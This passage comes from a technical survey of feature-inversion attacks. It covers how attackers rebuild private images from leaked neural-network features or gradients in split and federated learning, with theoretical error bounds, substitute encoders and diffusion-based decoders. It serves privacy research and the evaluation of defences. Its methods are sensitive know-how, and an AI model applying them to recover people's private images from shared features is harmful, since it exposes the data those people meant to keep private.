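When the decoder must come from a particular family, its error can exceed the floor for two reasons. The best decoder in the family may still have an error above the floor, and only a richer family can close that gap. Training may also fail to find that best decoder. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family never raises its lowest possible error, but in practice a larger network can still do worse because it may overfit. Their bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample grows with the family's complexity and typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

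Usable information also differs from Shannon information in that computation can create it. Decrypting a message, for example, adds a great deal of usable information without adding any Shannon information. The usable information in leaked features can therefore increase after the leak, as attackers get better architectures and more computing power, even though the features stay the same.

### Lower bounds on the error

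A lower bound on the floor would hold against every decoder, including those that nobody has built yet. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, derive one from conditional entropy, H(x | z), which measures how widely the possible images remain spread out for someone who has the features. For an image with d values, they show that

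floor per value ≥ (1 / 2πe) · exp(2H(x | z) / d)

For a given variance, a bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution, so high entropy requires high variance. The variance that remains once the features are known is the lowest mean squared error a decoder can reach.

However, the entropy of a continuous quantity falls without limit as the quantity becomes more certain, and reaches minus infinity when no uncertainty is left. If even one direction in an image is perfectly certain, the image's total entropy is minus infinity and the bound drops to zero.

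If an encoder receives two pixels, passes on the left one unchanged and discards the right one, no decoder can recover the discarded pixel, so the floor is above zero. But the left pixel is known exactly, which makes the entropy minus infinity and the bound zero. An ordinary classifier without added noise has the same problem. Its features restrict the image to the inputs that produce exactly those features, which removes all uncertainty in some directions, however many others the classifier discards. The bound is also zero for the pixel that is exactly 0.2 or 0.8, whose floor is 0.09.

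Xia and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the features, which leaves every direction at least slightly uncertain. To get a bound they can compute, they model the features as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Their formula contains the term

½ · log(|Σᵢ + Σₚ| / |Σₚ|)

where Σᵢ is the spread of cluster i and Σₚ that of the noise. As the noise shrinks, this term grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. The formula also needs the entropy of the images themselves, which Xia and colleagues treat as an unknown constant. It can therefore show which of two encoders should be harder to invert more easily than it can certify a particular number of decibels.

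*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measures the encoder's sensitivity relative to noise with a single number, dFIL. The Jacobian J lists how much each feature changes when each pixel changes slightly. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the features, the Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ / σ², and dFIL is the sum of its diagonal divided by d. A high dFIL means that small changes in the image stand out clearly from the noise.

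A classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, puts the error at 1 / dFIL or more. But it covers only unbiased attacks, whose outputs equal the true image when averaged over the noise. Trained decoders are biased because they lean on their image prior. In an extreme case, a decoder could ignore the features and always output the average image. Its error would be the variance of the data, even if the bound demanded a much larger one. Maeng and colleagues therefore use the van Trees inequality, which holds for any attack:

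average error per value ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + prior information / d)

The prior information is large when images are easy to guess without any features. Maeng and colleagues tested the bound on artificial data with 784 values per example, where they could calculate the prior exactly. The bound held for both a biased and an unbiased attack. For real images, they have to estimate the prior from samples. If the estimate understates what an attacker knows, the bound is too high, and a real attack's error can fall below it. The bound also requires a smooth encoder, so they replace operations such as ReLU and max pooling, both of which ResNet-50 uses.

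*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) improves on the 2023 bound, which sums the encoder's sensitivity over all directions and then inverts the total. A few well-preserved directions can therefore hide the loss of all the others. The new bound inverts the sensitivity in each direction separately and then averages the results.

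The two-pixel encoder shows the difference. Suppose that both pixels follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the encoder adds noise to the left pixel and discards the right one. All the bounds can then be worked out by hand:

| Noise (standard deviation) | True floor | Entropy bound (Xia and colleagues) | Fisher bound (Maeng and colleagues) | Directional bound (Hwang and colleagues) |
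|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0454 | 0.0090 | 0.0018 | 0.0454 |
| 0.003 | 0.0450 | 0.0009 | 0.00002 | 0.0450 |
| 0 | 0.0450 | 0 | 0 | 0.0450 |

As the noise shrinks, the floor hardly changes, because almost all of it comes from the discarded pixel. The two older bounds still shrink with the noise. The directional bound matches the floor in every row, partly because everything in this example is linear and Gaussian.

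The zero-noise row uses a separate version of the bound, which needs input directions to which the encoder is insensitive for every image. A classifier may be insensitive to the position of stripes in one photograph and to the texture of grass in another. Hwang and colleagues average the sensitivities over all images, so a direction that matters for even some images is excluded. ResNet-50's pooled vector has 2,048 numbers, so for any one photograph it can respond to at most 2,048 of the 150,528 input directions. In principle, 74 photographs with different sensitive directions would be enough to cover the whole input, and the noise-free bound would be zero again.

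Hwang and colleagues also extend their bounds to LPIPS and other distances between features. They tested the bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images, after smoothing the images with a little noise to meet the mathematical conditions. Large photographs and a frozen, noise-free classifier are a much harder case, where the practical way to learn about the lowest possible error is still to train better decoders and see how far the error falls.

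### Larger decoders for frozen encoders

Much of the recent progress on such decoders comes from research on image generation rather than on attacks. A representation autoencoder combines a frozen, pretrained vision encoder with a trained decoder. A separate model learns to generate new features, which the decoder turns into images. Because image quality depends on the decoder, researchers in this field have trained decoders on all of ImageNet and compared them carefully.

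*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained three sizes of vision transformer (ViT) to decode features from DINOv2-B. The rFID, where lower is better, fell from 0.58 with ViT-B, the smallest, to 0.50 with ViT-L, but only to 0.49 with ViT-XL. Compared with ViT-B, ViT-L used about three and a half times as much computation per image, and ViT-XL almost five times as much.

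The choice of encoder made a bigger difference. With the largest decoder, features from MAE-B gave an rFID of 0.16, compared with 0.49 for DINOv2-B and 0.53 for SigLIP2-B. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, which presumably helps it keep visual detail, while SigLIP2 learns from captions. Encoder size hardly mattered, as the small, base and large versions of DINOv2 scored 0.52, 0.49 and 0.52.

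These scores can't show how much of the error comes from information the encoder lost and how much comes from the decoder, because rFID measures only realism. Zheng and colleagues also trained with an adversarial loss, which directly rewards realistic output. A larger decoder might have improved its rFID by generating more convincing texture without recovering any more information from the features.

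Researchers disagree about how much detail such encoders keep. Zheng and colleagues take their results as evidence against the common view that encoders trained to capture meaning discard low-level detail. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, argue that the features do lack colour and texture. They added a small second encoder that uses the image to adjust the features from the frozen encoder, DINOv3. The decoder then reached 32.5 dB on ImageNet, compared with 31.0 dB for FLUX-VAE, an autoencoder built for reconstruction.

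The adjusted features were still almost the same as the originals, with a similarity score of 0.99. This result fits both the view that the second encoder supplied missing detail and the view that it rewrote existing detail in a form the decoder could use. In either case, very small differences between features can carry most of the fine detail in a picture. Such detail is also fragile, and visible artefacts appeared in the output when Liu and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the features.

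### Decoders trained on the wrong features

A decoder with plenty of capacity can still fail because the features it receives differ from the ones it was trained on. *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this using a frozen DINOv3-L encoder and decoders with the same architecture, number of weights and training budget. The decoders differed only in their training method and the mix of layers they learned from. One learned from the average of all 23 layers used in the study, and another from the average of seven layers in the deeper half.

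A third decoder learned from random mixes, a method Du and colleagues call FuseReg. For each training image, they drop every layer with a probability of 95%, make sure that at least one is left, and average the rest. All three decoders then received features from 50,000 new images in three forms, with these results in PSNR:

| Decoder trained on | Layer 11 alone | Seven-layer average | 23-layer average |
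|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer average | 17.50 dB | 22.58 dB | 18.37 dB |
| 23-layer average | 14.31 dB | 12.51 dB | 27.04 dB |
| Random mixes (FuseReg) | 25.13 dB | 23.77 dB | 27.52 dB |

Layer 11 contains the same information in all three rows, so the floor is the same and the whole 10.8 dB difference between the worst and best decoders is shortfall. The worst decoder, trained on the 23-layer average, has twelve times the squared error of the best, so at least 92% of the error in its reconstructions came from the decoder itself.

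Reconstructions from layer 11 could probably exceed 25.13 dB. With a drop rate of 95%, a little over half of the training mixes consist of a single layer, and each layer appears alone in only about 2% of all mixes. A decoder trained only on layer 11 would receive that layer alone in every training example.

Dropping even a few layers during training improves the decoder considerably. In a separate series, Du and colleagues varied the drop rate and tested each decoder on layer 11 alone. The score was 15.8 dB without dropping and 20.8 dB with a drop rate of only 5%, which removes about one layer in 23, although the decoder would almost never have seen a single layer on its own in training. The score on the full average also rose, from 27.1 to 28.6 dB, so at least 29% of the standard decoder's squared error was avoidable even on the features it was trained for.

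The FuseReg decoders' outputs were closer to the originals pixel by pixel, but as a group they looked slightly less like real photographs, as expected from the perception-distortion trade-off. On the full average, rFID worsened from 0.19 to 0.27 at a drop rate of 5%, and to 0.42 at 95%.

A mismatch between the decoder and the features can make a defence look stronger than it is. If an engineer changes the features that a device sends and tests the change with a decoder trained on the old ones, the reconstructions may fall to 14 dB, which looks like strong protection. An attacker who trains a decoder on the new features could still reach 25 dB. Testing a larger decoder trained on the old features would not reveal the problem, because it would have the same mismatch.

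### Deeper layers and combined layers

With the encoder fixed, the floor depends mainly on which layer the features come from. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so it can't add information about the picture. If the features come from one layer at a time, the floor can therefore only rise or stay level with depth. Measured errors don't have to follow this rule, because a shallow layer may be harder for a given decoder to reconstruct from, but in ResNet-50 they did. The network has four groups, each made of several blocks of layers, and Ren and colleagues attacked the output of the third block in each group. This is the last block in the first and fourth groups, but not in the second and third. They also had an ordinary ResNet-50 classify the reconstructions and counted how often it gave the correct label for the original photograph.

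| Point in ResNet-50 | PSNR | Reconstructions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First group, block 3 of 3 | 30.01 dB | 71.3% |
| Second group, block 3 of 4 | 29.65 dB | 71.0% |
| Third group, block 3 of 6 | 26.29 dB | 69.8% |
| Fourth group, block 3 of 3 | 20.31 dB | 36.8% |

Most of the loss occurs towards the end. PSNR hardly changes from the first point to the second, then falls by 3.4 dB to the third and by another 6 dB to the fourth. The reconstructions remain almost as recognisable up to the third point, even though the squared error has more than doubled by then. Splitting this network after the third block of the second group, instead of at the end of the first group, adds work for the device but hardly any privacy against this decoder.

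Some of this pattern may come from the decoder rather than the classifier. The decoder produces its pictures through a fixed, pretrained image autoencoder, whose own errors limit the score at every depth. This may partly explain why the first two results are so similar. At the fourth point, the decoder had to learn the hardest mapping from only 4,096 training images, so some of the 6 dB may come from its failure to learn that mapping fully.

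Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, gave the decoder features from earlier layers as well as the last. They summed the last K layers of DINOv3-L element by element, so the result was no larger than a single layer. Raising K from 1 (the last layer alone) to 23 improved their decoder's reconstructions from 18.9 dB to 27.0 dB and lowered the rFID from 0.60 to 0.18. The squared error fell by a factor of more than six without any change to the encoder's weights.

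The earlier layers most likely contain detail that the last one has lost or made harder to recover. How the layers are combined seems to matter little for reconstruction. Singh and colleagues also tried joining the layers end to end and compressing them with a fixed random matrix, instead of adding them. With eight layers, this gave an rFID of 0.268, compared with 0.264 for the sum.

A simple linear classifier reached 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet with the last layer and 85.2% with the sum of 23 layers, yet the quality of a decoder's reconstructions from the two differed by 8 dB. Accuracy on the task therefore doesn't show how much of the picture has leaked. An attacker on a split-inference link receives only the layers that the device sends. A system that sends or stores features from several depths exposes much more than the deepest layer alone would.

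## How much auxiliary data a decoder needs, and how similar it must be

A decoder trained on squared error learns an average of the auxiliary images that fit the features. Adding more images brings it closer to that average, but using a different kind of image changes the average. Training on pairs of images and features ties the decoder to the encoder that produced the features, so an attacker who can't query that encoder has to learn its behaviour some other way. Many experiments change more than one of the number of images, the kind of image, and access to the encoder at once, which makes their results easy to misread.

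### The number of images

In *Scale-MIA*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of auxiliary data on CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. In the attack, a malicious server in federated learning extracts a batch of features from the devices' model updates and then decodes them. With batches of 16 images, the average PSNR was 25.1 dB after training on 500 auxiliary images, 25.4 dB with 1,500, 27.9 dB with 5,000 and 29.4 dB with 50,000.

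Using a hundred times as much auxiliary data cut the squared error to a little over a third of its original value. Shi and colleagues count an image as recovered if its PSNR is above 18 dB, and 98% of images were recovered at every amount of data. With batches of 256, the share recovered rose only from 69% to 73%. Most failures happen before decoding, when the server can't separate the features of two images and gets a mixture of both. Training the decoder on more data doesn't fix that. Their server also trains the encoder on the auxiliary images, so these results may not apply to a classifier that someone else has trained.

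Ren and colleagues ran a similar test on a frozen encoder, using features from ResNet-50's last group of layers. They cut the number of training pairs from 4,096 to 128 and tested on 1,000 new images. ResNet-50 again classified the reconstructions. A vision-language model also described each original and its reconstruction, then judged whether the two descriptions had the same main object.

| Training pairs | PSNR | Classified correctly | Same main object |
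|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20.3 dB | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| 1,024 | 20.0 dB | 27.7% | 14.5% |
| 256 | 19.5 dB | 31.1% | 12.8% |
| 128 | 19.0 dB | 27.7% | 12.5% |

With one thirty-second of the pairs, the squared error was only 35% higher. Recognition didn't fall steadily, since 256 pairs gave more correct labels than 1,024, but with 1,000 test images the three-point gap could be partly chance. The 128 training images can cover at most 128 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so most classes had no example.

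The 27.7% is less impressive given that deep image prior reached 27.3% without auxiliary images, although that method needs the encoder's weights and its PSNR was much lower. Still, 128 pairs are so few that a service would need an extremely low limit on how many images a user can submit to stop this attack.

### What a pretrained image model contributes

Ren and colleagues could use so few pairs because most of their decoder had already been trained on photographs. A decoder that starts from random weights has to learn what edges, skin and grass look like, as well as which features correspond to them. Only learning this correspondence requires features from the target encoder. What things look like can be learned from any large collection of photographs, and there are already published weights for image models trained on such collections.

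The trained part of Ren and colleagues' decoder translates features into the compact code of a pretrained autoencoder, whose own decoder produces the pixels. The trained part therefore has far fewer values to predict than if it produced the pixels itself. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, for example, represents a 224 by 224 pixel photograph with 3,136 numbers instead of 150,528. After this translation, a refinement stage built on Stable Diffusion 2.1 corrects the code, and most of its weights also stay frozen.

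The refinement stage made the reconstructions much easier to recognize but barely changed PSNR. With the same 4,096 pairs, ResNet-50 correctly classified 36.8% of the reconstructions with refinement and only 4.4% without it.

The 4,096 images are only a small part of the data behind the result, because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on an enormous number of pictures from the web. That training helps a decoder reconstruct ordinary photographs. It would probably help less with X-rays or telescope images, so the attacker might need many more images of that kind.

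### Similarity to the target images

Take again the pixel that the features leave undecided between 0.2 and 0.8. Both values are equally common in the target images, but 0.8 is nine times as common in the auxiliary images. An ideal decoder trained on the auxiliary images outputs their average, 0.74, when the right average for the target images is 0.5. In general, such a decoder's error on the target images is

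E‖x − m(z)‖² + E‖m(z) − m_aux(z)‖²

where m is the conditional mean for the target images and m_aux the one for the auxiliary images. For the pixel, this gives 0.09 + 0.24² = 0.148, which lowers the PSNR from 10.5 to 8.3 dB. More auxiliary images of the same kind would not reduce the second term. If the features had determined the pixel exactly, the two averages would have been the same and the mismatch harmless. Similarity should therefore matter more for deep layers, whose features leave more undecided.

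A real decoder also has a problem with unfamiliar images because their features may lie outside the range covered in training, where it has not learned what to output.

Shi and colleagues tested an extreme case by training a decoder on 500 pictures of monarch butterflies, then using it to reconstruct 500 pictures of sulphur butterflies and 500 of frogs. With batches of 16, they recovered 98.5% of the sulphur butterflies, at an average of 23.2 dB, but only 70% of the frogs, at 20.3 dB. The squared error was about twice as high for frogs. The real gap in quality is probably larger, because the averages appear to include only the recovered images.

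Their comparison of one class with ten is harder to interpret because the amount of data changed along with the number of classes. A server that trained on a single CIFAR-10 class, and attacked only images of that class, reached 25.1 dB with batches of 16. With all ten classes it reached 29.4 dB, the same result as in the test with 50,000 images, but a single class has only 5,000 training images. If the single-class server used all 5,000, the fairer comparison is with 5,000 images from all classes, which gave 27.9 dB. The results also did not improve steadily with variety, since two classes gave 24.8 dB and three gave 25.3 dB.

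*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) offers a cleaner test because every row below used 5,000 auxiliary images. Its attack, FORA, has no access to the encoder, so it has to train a substitute encoder as well as a decoder. The auxiliary images for attacking CIFAR-10 normally come from CINIC-10, a separate dataset with the same ten classes.

| Auxiliary images | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10's own test set | 22.8 dB | 0.207 |
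| CINIC-10, all classes | 22.2 dB | 0.252 |
| CINIC-10, vehicles only | 20.4 dB | 0.300 |
| CINIC-10, animals only | 18.4 dB | 0.395 |

Taking the auxiliary images from a new source lowered reconstruction quality by 0.6 dB, and leaving out whole categories lowered it by another 1.8 to 3.8 dB. The four vehicle classes made better training data than the six animal classes. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* attributes this to the greater variety among pictures of vehicles, which helps the substitute encoder generalise.

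Auxiliary images of the same subject aren't always similar enough. When FORA attacked CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it reached 21.6 dB with other CelebA images but only 17.1 dB with the same number of images from FFHQ, another face dataset. Differences in how the two datasets select and align their faces may explain the gap. Qiu and colleagues' GAN search also did worse with a generator trained on a different face dataset.

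FORA was less sensitive to the amount of data. Halving the auxiliary sets, from 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CelebA, changed the results very little. With a fifth of the original images, the reconstructions were slightly worse but kept their outlines and most of their detail.

### From ImageNet to COCO

Ren and colleagues trained a decoder on ImageNet and applied it, without further training, to COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. The reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.115. At the looser of two thresholds, an object detector's results on the reconstructions agreed with its results on the originals 69% of the time. The best of three search methods that fit each image separately reached 50%.

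This seems to contradict the frog result, which Shi and colleagues explain by saying that autoencoders can only reconstruct images similar to their training images. But ImageNet is far more varied than 500 pictures of one butterfly species, and it shares many objects and backgrounds with COCO. The pretrained image model had also learned from a much wider range of pictures.

The encoders also differed. ResNet-50 had trained on all of ImageNet, and the dataset was new only to the decoder. In the butterfly experiment, the encoder, like the decoder, had trained only on monarchs, so it may have discarded details needed to reconstruct images of frogs.

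The COCO score of 0.115 probably also benefited from the use of features from a shallow layer. On ImageNet, the same method had an LPIPS of 0.100 on features from ResNet-50's first group of layers and 0.397 on features from the last. The COCO score is close to the 0.100, which suggests that its features were also shallow, and reconstruction from shallow features depends little on the prior. The result is therefore weak evidence that a decoder for deep features would transfer equally well.

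### A parallel from gradient inversion

*Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used the same method to reconstruct images from gradients, the model changes that devices report in federated learning. The server knows the shared model, so it can compute the gradient for each auxiliary image and train a network to turn gradients into images. On CIFAR-10, with a small classifier called LeNet, 5,000 auxiliary images worked nearly as well as 50,000.

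To test how similar the auxiliary data must be, Wu and colleagues split the ten classes in half. They trained the shared model only on the first half and drew the attacker's auxiliary images from the two halves in varying proportions. When all the auxiliary images came from the second half, the error was very high. When just 250 of them, or 1%, came from the first half, the attack again beat earlier search methods on gradients altered to protect the images.

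Wu and colleagues also reduced the error without any images from the right classes. They used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. For each pattern, they calculated the mean and variance of its strength across the available images, then drew new strengths from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. They converted the new strengths back into synthetic images and added these to the training set.

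The table shows the mean squared error for single images. The search method uses a trained image generator. The last three rows show results with a defence applied to the gradient before the server receives it.

| Gradient | Search method | Trained on the right classes | Trained on other classes plus synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Only the signs | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
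| Most values set to zero | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Added noise | 0.124 | 0.012 | 0.029 |

The trained network did worse than the search on unchanged gradients. It did better on defended ones because Wu and colleagues applied the same defence to its training gradients. Even with the wrong classes, it matched or beat the search against all three defences.

The synthetic images contain no recognisable objects, so they can't have taught the network what the missing classes look like. They do share photographs' balance of coarse and fine patterns. When Wu and colleagues drew the pixels from bell curves, which loses that balance, the error on unchanged gradients rose from 0.015 to 0.045. An attacker who lacks images of the right subject may therefore still gain from images with a similar general texture.

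Missing classes may harm gradient inversion more than feature inversion, because a gradient depends on the image's label as well as the image. When classes were missing from its auxiliary data, FORA's reconstructions lost a few decibels but didn't collapse.

### Building a substitute encoder

An attacker who can't query the encoder has leaked features and auxiliary images, but no matching pairs of the two. Most research on this problem concerns split learning, in which a device and a server train a network together, with the first layers on the device and the rest on the server. The server sees the features of every training image but can't run the device's layers on its own images. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* points out that many earlier attacks assume the server can do this.

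The usual solution is to train a substitute encoder, run the auxiliary images through it, and train a decoder on the resulting pairs of features and images. The decoder then works on the real features only to the extent that the substitute behaves like the real encoder.

The server can use its own half of the network to infer something about how the device's half encodes images. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) first trained a substitute for the device's half so that the server's frozen half could correctly classify the auxiliary images from the substitute's features. The decoder inverted the substitute's features very accurately but failed on the device's real features. The server's half can produce the right label from many different kinds of features, so a correct label doesn't show that the substitute encodes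 images the way the device does.

Zhu and colleagues therefore added a discriminator d, a network that learns to tell the device's features from the substitute's. The substitute f̂ now minimises

classification loss + λ · (−log d(f̂(x)))

where d(f̂(x)) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the features being real, and λ sets the weight of this term. A second discriminator helps the decoder produce realistic images from the device's features. On CIFAR-10, with the network cut at a depth where the simple version had failed, the complete attack, SDAR, reached a mean squared error below 0.025. According to *LightSplit* (2026), it reconstructs images as well as an attack that manipulates the device's training, which a device could detect.

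FORA compares the two sets of features using a discriminator and the maximum mean discrepancy, which passes both sets through a family of functions and compares the averages. This discrepancy is small if the two sets have similar distributions. FORA doesn't use the server's half or require knowledge of the device's architecture, and substitutes built from three different kinds of layers gave similar results.

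*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* compares FORA with two earlier attacks. UnSplit uses no auxiliary images and searches for the encoder's weights and the input at the same time, which requires knowing the architecture. PCAT trains its substitute through the server's half, and in this test it had 5% of the device's private images to train on. These are the PSNR scores on CIFAR-10:

| Cut, from shallow to deep | UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
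|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 dB | 22.1 dB | 25.9 dB |
| 2 | 10.5 dB | 17.3 dB | 22.2 dB |
| 3 | 11.1 dB | 13.2 dB | 18.9 dB |
| 4 | 8.6 dB | 11.1 dB | 10.5 dB |

A plain grey rectangle might score as well as UnSplit. FORA, which used no private images, beat PCAT at the first three cuts, but all three attacks failed at the deepest cut. FORA's substitute encoder was also the closest to the real one. At the second cut, its features had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the real features (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with 0.59 for PCAT and 0.20 for UnSplit.

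Matching the overall distribution of two sets of features doesn't guarantee that the features of each image match. For example, most photographs look just as natural when mirrored, so if a substitute encoder mirrored every image before encoding it, its features would have almost the same distribution as the real ones, and a discriminator could hardly tell them apart. The decoder would then return every target image mirrored. Convolutional layers make this particular mistake unlikely because they keep the left side of the image on the left side of the feature map, but a feature vector has no grid to prevent it.

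Some attacks don't use the substitute. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one called FSA, which uses a cycle-consistent GAN to translate the leaked features into those of a pretrained autoencoder. The GAN learns from unmatched examples by requiring that features translated and then translated back match the originals. The autoencoder's decoder can then produce the image.

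### Training on features alone

Park, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GCA*, tested an attacker who has features but no images at all. In their federated-learning method, each device trains its own autoencoder and uploads only a sample of its features. The simulated server trains a decoder D̃, which turns features into an image, together with an encoder Ẽ, which turns the image back into features. Training minimises

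Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − Ẽ(D̃(zᵢ))‖²

This loss compares only features, so it can reach zero even when the decoded images are meaningless. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each image had 1,024 features and 3,072 pixel values. The decoder could write the scaled features into the first third of the pixel values and the encoder could read them back, giving zero loss for an image that looks like static.

An attacker who sees only the uploaded features can't be sure what the original images looked like, however well the decoder is trained. Suppose one device has ordinary photographs x and an encoder E. Another has their negatives, 1 − x, and an encoder that inverts the brightness before applying E. Both upload exactly the same features, so the attacker can't tell whether they came from the photographs or the negatives. Park and colleagues prove the same result for every one-to-one transformation that preserves the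 distances between images, including any fixed reordering of the pixels.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) reports a similar ambiguity when an attacker tries to recover training data from a network's weights. Many different datasets can fit the weights about equally well, and in experiments the attack became less effective as the attacker knew less about the data's range.

In Park and colleagues' tests, the attacking server also searched for inputs that its trained networks reproduced well, and used the reproductions as its guesses at the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing pictures, even the closest guess was farther from a training image than a random clothing picture would be on average, with a squared distance about 14 times as large.

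This doesn't show that the features are safe to share. A server that knew the devices held pictures of clothing could collect similar pictures and fit a substitute encoder to the uploaded features, as FORA does. Even without pairs of images and features, such pictures would help rule out reconstructions that look like static or photographic negatives. Park and colleagues leave stronger attackers to future work.

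## Decoders that generate missing detail

A generative decoder produces one sharp image, filling in detail that the features don't specify. For the two striped shirts with identical features, it would output one of the shirts at full contrast, whereas a decoder trained on squared error would output grey. The sharp image's PSNR can be up to 3 dB lower, even when the decoder samples correctly from the possible pictures, but people and vision models recognise much more in it.

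A decoder that generates missing detail is harder to train because the auxiliary data contain only one image for each set of features. The training method therefore has to reward plausible detail without examples of the other images that could fit the same features.

### Perceptual and adversarial losses

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, replaced the pixel error of their earlier decoders with a weighted sum of three errors:

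λ₁ ‖C(D(z)) − C(x)‖² − λ₂ log d(D(z)) + λ₃ ‖D(z) − x‖²

The first term, the perceptual loss, compares features of the original and the reconstruction, both computed by a fixed network C. These features change little when a stripe moves by a pixel but a lot when stripes blur into grey. The second term is the adversarial loss. A discriminator d is trained alongside the decoder to distinguish the decoder's outputs from real photographs, and d(D(z)) is its estimate of the probability that an output is real. The third term is the ordinary pixel error.

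To see what each term does, Dosovitskiy and Brox removed terms while inverting AlexNet's FC6 layer. Pixel error alone gave the usual blurry images. Pixel error with the adversarial loss gave sharp images, but their objects did not match those in the originals, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blurry image satisfies both terms. Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy. Removing the pixel error harmed the images least, though training became less stable and artefacts appeared at the borders.

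On FC6, the full loss produced sharper images but raised the pixel error from 46% to 55% of the average distance between two test images, an increase of roughly 1.5 dB. The error between the AlexNet features of the reconstruction and those of the original fell from 79% to 48%.

This decoder always returned the same image for the same features. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding it random noise so that it could produce several versions, but nothing in the loss rewards variety, so the decoder could ignore the noise. They left the problem open. Zheng and colleagues still use a similar combined loss, training their decoders on a sum of absolute pixel error, LPIPS and an adversarial loss.

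### Diffusion guided by features

Diffusion models produce variety because they build each image from random noise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DIA*, trained one to invert features. In training, they add random noise ε to a picture x and give the network the noisy picture x_t, the features z and the noise level t. The network has to predict the noise, and the loss is

‖ε̂(x_t, z, t) − ε‖², where x_t = √γ_t · x + √(1 − γ_t) · ε

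The number γ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 noise levels. To invert new features, the attack starts from pure noise and works back through all 1,000 levels, removing some of the predicted noise at each level.

The loss is still a squared error, so each prediction is an average over the pictures that remain possible, and that range narrows as the image takes shape. If chance makes an early version of the shirt slightly more like A than B, the next prediction gives A more weight. The final image then shows A at full contrast, though another run can end at B.

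The way the features enter the network made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues attached the features to the noisy image at the input, the results had visible artefacts, perhaps because the features' influence faded on the way through the network. They therefore added a companion network that processes only the features and passes its results to every level of the main network. They also tested cross-attention, a common way to give an image generator a text prompt. These are the PSNR scores on CIFAR-10, with 40,000 training images:

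| Target and cut | Best earlier decoder | Diffusion, cross-attention | Diffusion, companion network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, layer 4 | 24.3 dB | 20.3 dB | 31.8 dB |
| Small classifier, layer 6 | 19.6 dB | 17.6 dB | 19.8 dB |
| ResNet-18, first cut | 24.9 dB | 15.7 dB | 29.1 dB |
| ResNet-18, second cut | 24.5 dB | 15.5 dB | 28.3 dB |

Inventing detail doesn't raise PSNR, so it can't explain the large gains. At layer 4 of the small classifier, the squared error fell by 82%, so at least 82% of the earlier decoder's error was avoidable. At layer 6, PSNR hardly changed, but SSIM rose from 0.44 to 0.50.

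Chen and colleagues trained their diffusion model from scratch on tiny images. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) instead used a version of Stable Diffusion that could already generate photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. They froze it and attached a ControlNet, which consists of trainable copies of the model's blocks. The copies receive the features and add their output to that of the frozen blocks. The weights of the layers connecting the copies to the frozen blocks start at zero, so the ControlNet has no effect on the model's output when training begins.

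For ResNet-50, FeatInv enlarges the last 7 by 7 feature map to 32 by 32 positions, and a small convolutional network reduces its 2,048 channels to 320. Training took three passes over ImageNet, or 45 to 60 hours on two L40 GPUs, depending on the encoder.

Neukirch and colleagues aimed for natural images whose features match the given ones, rather than exact copies of the originals. They tested this on 10,000 images by running the encoder's own classifier on each reconstruction and comparing the top label with the original's. They also trained a second set of decoders on the pooled vector alone.

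| Encoder | Same top label, full map | Same top label, pooled vector | FID, full map | FID, pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% | 12.3 | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% | 7.1 | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% | 11.6 | 36.2 |

Pooling removed most of the information this decoder could use. That is relevant to databases that store one vector per picture, but it is weak evidence that such vectors are safe. Neukirch and colleagues copied the vector to every position to fit a decoder built for maps, and a decoder designed for vectors might do better. Even this decoder got the exact label right about a fifth of the time, out of 1,000 possible labels.

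In the black-box version of their attack, Zhang and colleagues train a network to predict a pretrained diffusion model's starting input from the features. The diffusion model then runs without using the features again. DIA and FeatInv instead start from noise that is independent of the features, and use the features only to guide the steps that follow.

### Flow matching

The two newest decoders use flow matching, a method related to diffusion that moves samples along straight lines. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) describes its central question as how to move samples so that a simple distribution gradually becomes the data distribution.

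Each training example is a straight line from a starting point to a real image. The network receives a random point on the line and learns to predict the direction and speed of travel. After training on many such lines, it can move a new starting point to an image in a series of small steps.

Let s be the starting point, c the end point, and t the fraction of the way travelled. The point on the line is

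p_t = (1 − t) · s + t · c

and the network v learns by minimising

E‖v(p_t, t) − (c − s)‖²

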